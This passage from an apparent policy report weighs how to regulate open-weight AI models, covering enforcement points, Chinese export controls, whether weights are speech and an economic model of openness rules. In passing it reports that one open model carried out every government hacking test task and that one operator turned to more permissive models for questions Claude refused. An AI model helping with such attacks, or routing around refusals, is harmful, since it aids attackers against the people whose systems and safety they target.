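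Attackers' choices offer some indirect evidence. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that hackers were automating the creation of premium accounts and pooling them to reach hosted models. They would have had less reason to do this if open models had served them equally well. Their preferences may change as open models improve. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers did not have to modify or trick it, according to Martin.

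The benefits are just as hard to count. A company that uses an open model to repair a flaw has little reason to announce it, and nobody can be sure which attacks the repair prevented. Hugging Face described its use of GLM-5.2 because it was already disclosing a break-in. Regulators could improve the evidence by asking organizations that report attacks which models the attackers and defenders used, whether those models were hosted or downloaded, and how investigators know.

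### Hacking and biology

A software company can write one fix and send it to millions of machines at almost no cost. Human bodies can't be fixed that way, because a vaccine takes time to develop, test and manufacture, and people then have to take it. Screening DNA orders can make an attack harder, but it doesn't protect anyone from a virus already released.

Vetted access also leaves out many more defenders in computer security than in biology. Every hospital, school and small business needs to protect its computers, and no host could vet them all. But the people who could turn a model's help into vaccines or treatments mostly work in laboratories and companies that a host can identify.

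The difference is not absolute, since many computer systems go unrepaired for years. The hacking cases also provide no evidence of how often people misuse open models in biology. Anthropic's biological cases involved its own hosted models, although one operator used more permissive models for the questions that Claude would refuse. The case for caution in biology depends more on how severe an attack could be and how slow the defenses are than on any record of misuse.

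A regulator could reasonably give a developer some credit for helping defenders against hacking, especially if those defenders have had time to fix their systems before the weights come out. For a model with dangerous biological abilities, the developer should have to show that publishing the weights offers benefits that vetted laboratories could not get through hosted access.

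## Whether conditions on published weights can be enforced

Once a developer publishes its weights, a regulator that had to control only one company has to deal with platforms, cloud companies and users in many countries, most of them outside its authority. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) asks whether a government could implement a ban on open weights at all, and what a ban would mean for countries that want to control their own technology.

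### Where a rule could act

The earliest point at which a regulator can enforce conditions is before publication, when one order can keep the weights from everyone, including the best-equipped attackers, unless they steal the model or train a copy on its answers. The developer has offices, staff and money that a court can reach. But the order has no force over developers in other countries, and the regulator could miss a domestic developer it doesn't know about, though a training run for a leading model is hard to hide.

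Once weights are public, the next place to enforce conditions is the platforms that distribute them. A takedown at a platform such as Hugging Face deters casual misusers and makes altered versions harder to find, but it does not remove copies that people have already saved. In MacCarthy's article for Tech Policy Press, the AI reporter Tony Peng objects that "once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes", and that an American ban would therefore stop only legitimate American companies and researchers.

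A platform can recognize an exact copy of a model by its digital fingerprint, but even slight fine-tuning changes the fingerprint. The regulator would also have to decide which modified versions its order covers. In June, for example, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, Lawfare reports. An order against Qwen might or might not apply to Rio's version, and the same question would arise for thousands of other models.

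Cloud companies matter to enforcement because the strongest open models need more hardware than most people own. Some run a model themselves and sell access through an API. They know which model they are serving, so a regulator could require them to check customers' identities, filter requests and close abusive accounts, as a closed model's developer does. Others rent out bare servers and usually can't tell what a customer is running without inspecting private data. A rule for the first group would restore much of the protection that a model loses on publication, but only where people choose a supervised host. Attackers could instead rent a bare server, use a foreign provider or hijack someone else's machine.

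A government could also forbid businesses to use a model. Banks, hospitals and software companies would mostly obey, because they are audited and have contracts and reputations to protect. They are the easiest users to regulate, but also the least likely to carry out an attack. The rule could still prevent accidents, such as a company offering the public an open model whose refusals it has unintentionally weakened. It could also deprive the developer of paying customers, which might persuade it to submit later models for testing.

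An agreement between governments could restrict developers in each participating country before they publish, but it would do little without China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that in September the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither obliges anyone to withhold a model. A binding agreement would also need a way to check that no participant was quietly letting its companies publish, although public releases are easy to see. It still wouldn't bind developers in countries that didn't join.

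### What an American or European license changes for a Chinese model

No American or European official can order Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, to keep its next model private. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers that place a model on the European market. The Commission can fine them, but it may struggle to collect from a company that gives its weights away and has few assets in Europe. A license would therefore affect Chinese models mainly through platforms, cloud companies and customers.

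*Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler 2026) argues that neither banning advanced Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy 2026) recommends treating them like any other models, through mandatory safety testing. An advantage of testing is that governments can do some of it without the developer's help. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot AI published it, but they had no power to delay the release, so they could only warn people about what was coming.

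A license that binds only domestic developers also has a drawback abroad. An essay in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would be porous and ineffective and would reduce American influence. It recommends deciding how to release each model according to its risks instead. Countries that want a model they can run themselves would turn to Chinese ones. An essay in Lawfare compares China's open weights to the subsidized telecom equipment it supplied to poorer countries. Ethiopia, which depended on a Chinese supplier for its network, needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. The comparison is limited because no supplier can switch off a downloaded model.

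These drawbacks are a good reason to keep the list of refused models short, but they don't justify approving an American model that could help cause mass deaths. Chinese companies may not have released an equivalent, and the Chinese government may stop them from doing so.

### Whether China will keep allowing open release

Most Chinese laboratories publish their weights, according to *Two Loops* (2026) by the USCC, the congressional commission that studies China's economy and security. *Two Loops* describes a cycle in which low prices and open models attract users, whose work improves the models and attracts more users. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) add that openness helps China make up for a shortage of computing power and gives its chipmakers models to design for. Openness also lets China exploit the lack of any American legal tool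 for regulating published weights.

Companies have their own reasons to close their best models. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reported in April that Alibaba had released Qwen3.6-Plus and Z.ai had released GLM-5-Turbo without their weights, because developers need to make money. Z.ai later published the weights of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so the change was far from complete.

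The Chinese government is undecided about whether to restrict open models. In July, Reuters reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. They also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, says the options went as far as barring public release. In a speech nine days after the Reuters report, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also called for ensuring "security and controllability", and concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two.

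Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system in which developers could release basic models freely, the most advanced models would face a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China. This resembles the graded access that Tse and colleagues propose, except that the top tier would protect China's secrets and advantages as well as the public.

On October 16, the Chinese government published a draft list of export controls that included 23 AI technologies. The draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defense, core government work or critical information systems, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft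 would also prohibit exporting technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws.

The Chinese draft treats access almost the opposite way from the American order of June. It covers deploying a model abroad if the model contains restricted technology, but not access through APIs, websites and apps. A Chinese company could therefore keep serving foreign customers from its own computers, but would need permission to send them a model containing restricted technology. The commerce ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports and said the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain.

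CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from October, presents the draft as a sign that Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models may be changing. The API exclusion supports this reading, since it favors hosting over publication. The simplified procedure suggests otherwise, and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports the official position that the revision is routine. The draft's effect depends largely on how officials would treat a general-purpose model that is good at hacking. GLM-5.3 was already public when the draft appeared, but if a successor contained restricted technology, Z.ai would need a license to publish it, even under the simplified procedure. That requirement would come closer to licensing open release than any American or European rule now in force.

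The public could comment on the draft until November 15. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro that month, so the proposal alone did not stop the release of strong models. Regulators elsewhere should plan for more Chinese releases but not assume they will continue indefinitely.

### Whether weights are speech

In the United States, a requirement to get a license before publishing weights might also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. Courts are more suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech in advance, than of punishment afterward, because the public never hears what the government has stopped.

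Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. A classic restraint prohibits publication outright, for example by classifying a piece of research. Courts presume this is unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. An administrative restraint requires people to apply for permission under a set procedure. Mark and Scher think courts would probably permit licensing of model releases as an administrative restraint, even if they decided that the First Amendment protects AI development. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI work, but the paper also describes obstacles, including the need for Congress to pass a new law before an agency could act.

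The argument over weights begins with a 1990s case about encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written called Snuffle, but export rules required permission and the State Department refused. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999. It reasoned that source code is speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The court expressly did not decide whether object code, the version that computers run, is also speech. It then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, so the ruling is not binding. Other courts have adopted its reasoning, though in 2001 one of them still upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs.

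Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are closer to object code than to source code. They are billions of numbers that tell a machine what to do, and even an expert cannot read them the way a programmer reads source code. He also rejects the idea that anything that conveys information about itself counts as speech. Borrowing an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, he says that letting someone take apart a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make the padlock speech.

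He allows two exceptions. First, if the government restricted weights so tightly that people could not use AI models, it might violate the users' rights, just as a ban on selling a video game would. But most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. Second, someone might publish weights as a protest against regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to the message and restricted no more speech than necessary.

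In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) argues that such regulations must meet strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. He argues that a language model's weights are data, not instructions. People chose the text the model learned from, and the Supreme Court protects such choices when an editor compiles other people's speech. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained only on MSNBC's. He doesn't think it matters that nobody can read the weights directly, because nobody can read the etchings on a compact disc either.

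Rozenshtein's argument is stronger for most releases, because a model is mainly used to produce new answers to whatever its users ask, whereas a compact disc reproduces a particular song. The argument is less convincing for researchers, who publish weights so that others can check their results or study how a model works, which hosted access would not always allow. Paradis also limits his case to language models. He would give a protein-folding model only the protection that scientific data receives, so a license for biological models would be easier to defend even on his view.

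A license could survive strict scrutiny. Paradis notes that courts have sometimes upheld speech restrictions under this standard when national security was at stake. A license covering only models able to help cause mass deaths would have a much better chance than one covering every model above a certain size. But if weights count as speech, a ban on Chinese models would still be subject to the First Amendment even though the developers are foreign. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail.

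Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models, because people write, read and discuss them. Controls on publishing a training method would therefore be harder for a regulator to defend than controls on weights.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime for them anyway. The Supreme Court described the basic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A censor may hold back a film only for a short, fixed time. To hold it back longer, the censor must go to court and prove its case, and the court must rule promptly. Later cases add that the law must give officials clear standards.

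These protections would require a regulator of model weights to publish its capability limits, decide by a deadline, and defend any refusal before a judge. The holistic judgment that Tse and colleagues recommend would be hard to defend as a clear standard. A deadline is also riskier for weights than for films, since thorough testing takes months and nobody can reverse a mistaken approval. Even so, most of these protections would improve a license whether or not the Constitution requires them. Developers would know what they had to show, and officials would find it harder to refuse a model over its politics.

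### An economic model of openness rules

A rule also has to change what developers want to do. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, study rules that reward openness, such as the EU's exemption. Their model has two players: a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist who adapts it to a particular field. It treats openness as a number, ω, from 0 (not released) to 1 (everything public and no restrictions on use). The regulator first sets a threshold, θ, above which a model counts as open, and a penalty, p, which stands for the cost of complying with rules that open models escape. The game then has three steps:

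1. The developer and specialist bargain over how to divide revenue. The developer's share is δ.
2. The developer, whose model has starting performance α₀, chooses how open to make it.
3. The specialist decides whether to use the model and how far to improve it, to a new level of performance, α₁.

Revenue equals the final performance. The two players' profits are:

developer = (εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p, with the penalty applying only if ω < θ

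specialist = (1 − δ(1 − ω))α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω

Here ε is the reputation a developer gains from openness and c is the cost of running the model. A more open model is cheaper for the specialist to improve, but the specialist pays more of the running costs. The developer saves on running costs and gains reputation, but gives up revenue and pays more to document and release the model safely. Given these costs, the specialist does best to improve the model to α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω)/2.

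An example with invented inputs shows how the rule changes a release. Suppose δ is 0.5, ε is 0.3 and c is 0.1, and the developer has only three options. The table gives the developer's profit before any penalty, multiplied by 100.

| Starting performance | Hosted access (ω = 0.2) | Weights only (ω = 0.6) | Weights, code and data (ω = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model (α₀ = 0.2) | 5.8 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
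| Strong model (α₀ = 1) | 20.2 | −18.5 | −47.0 |

Without a rule, both developers host their models. With a threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 5, the weak model's developer would earn 0.8 from hosting, so it publishes the weights and earns 2.3. If the regulator raises the threshold to 0.9, publishing the weights alone no longer avoids the penalty. Full openness would earn 0.2, so the developer goes back to hosting, and the stricter definition of openness has made the model less open. Raising the penalty to 6 fixes this, because hosting would then lose money while full openness would still earn 0.2.

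Neither change affects the strong model, whose developer continues to host it and pay. If the penalty were above 20.2, the developer would withdraw the model, because every form of release would lose money.

The example fixes how revenue is divided, but in the full model the players negotiate the split. Qiu and colleagues find more generally that a model's starting performance determines whether a higher penalty or a higher threshold will change its release. They also find that developers prefer to close stronger models even without regulation, which fits Alibaba's and Z.ai's decisions to keep some of their best models private.

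A license for dangerous models would penalize openness instead of rewarding it. A developer would then withhold its weights only if the expected penalty exceeded its gain from publishing. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it, so a $50 million fine with a 5% chance of collection amounts to only $2.5 million. That is probably too little to stop a foreign company that gains customers and prestige from an open release. A larger fine helps little if the regulator can't collect it. If the rule used a total openness score, a developer might withhold one minor component to stay just below the threshold, so the rule should depend instead on whether outsiders can run the model.

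The model leaves out harm to the public, competition between developers, and governments' strategic reasons for wanting their companies to publish weights. It can therefore help a regulator predict how a developer will respond to a rule, but not decide how much openness is safe.

### What partial enforcement can achieve

A rule that many people evade can still prevent some harm. Suppose 100 people would misuse a published model. Ninety have little skill and would each do one unit of damage, while ten are capable and would each do 20. A ban enforced at platforms and cloud companies stops 80% of the first group and 10% of the second. It stops 73 of the 100 people but only 92 of the 290 units of damage, about 32%. These figures are invented, but a real ban would probably also stop a larger share of the people than of the damage, because skilled attackers are better at finding copies and hardware.

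The other likely benefit is delay. If a takedown makes altered versions hard to find for a few weeks, some defenders can fix their systems in that time. A few weeks would help very little against biological attacks, so refusing a license before publication is far more useful there than any ban afterward.

Much of the burden of enforcement falls on lawful users. A ban on business use restricts nearly all of them but stops few attackers. Inspecting rented servers would expose customers' private data, and small companies without their own hardware would lose access before large ones. Requiring supervised hosts to screen requests burdens lawful users less because they can keep using the model, though the filters will sometimes block legitimate work.

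A regulator could reduce the damage by exempting research and defensive work done on machines the users control. The exemption would have to be in place before an emergency like the July break-in at Hugging Face, whose investigators relied on a Chinese model.
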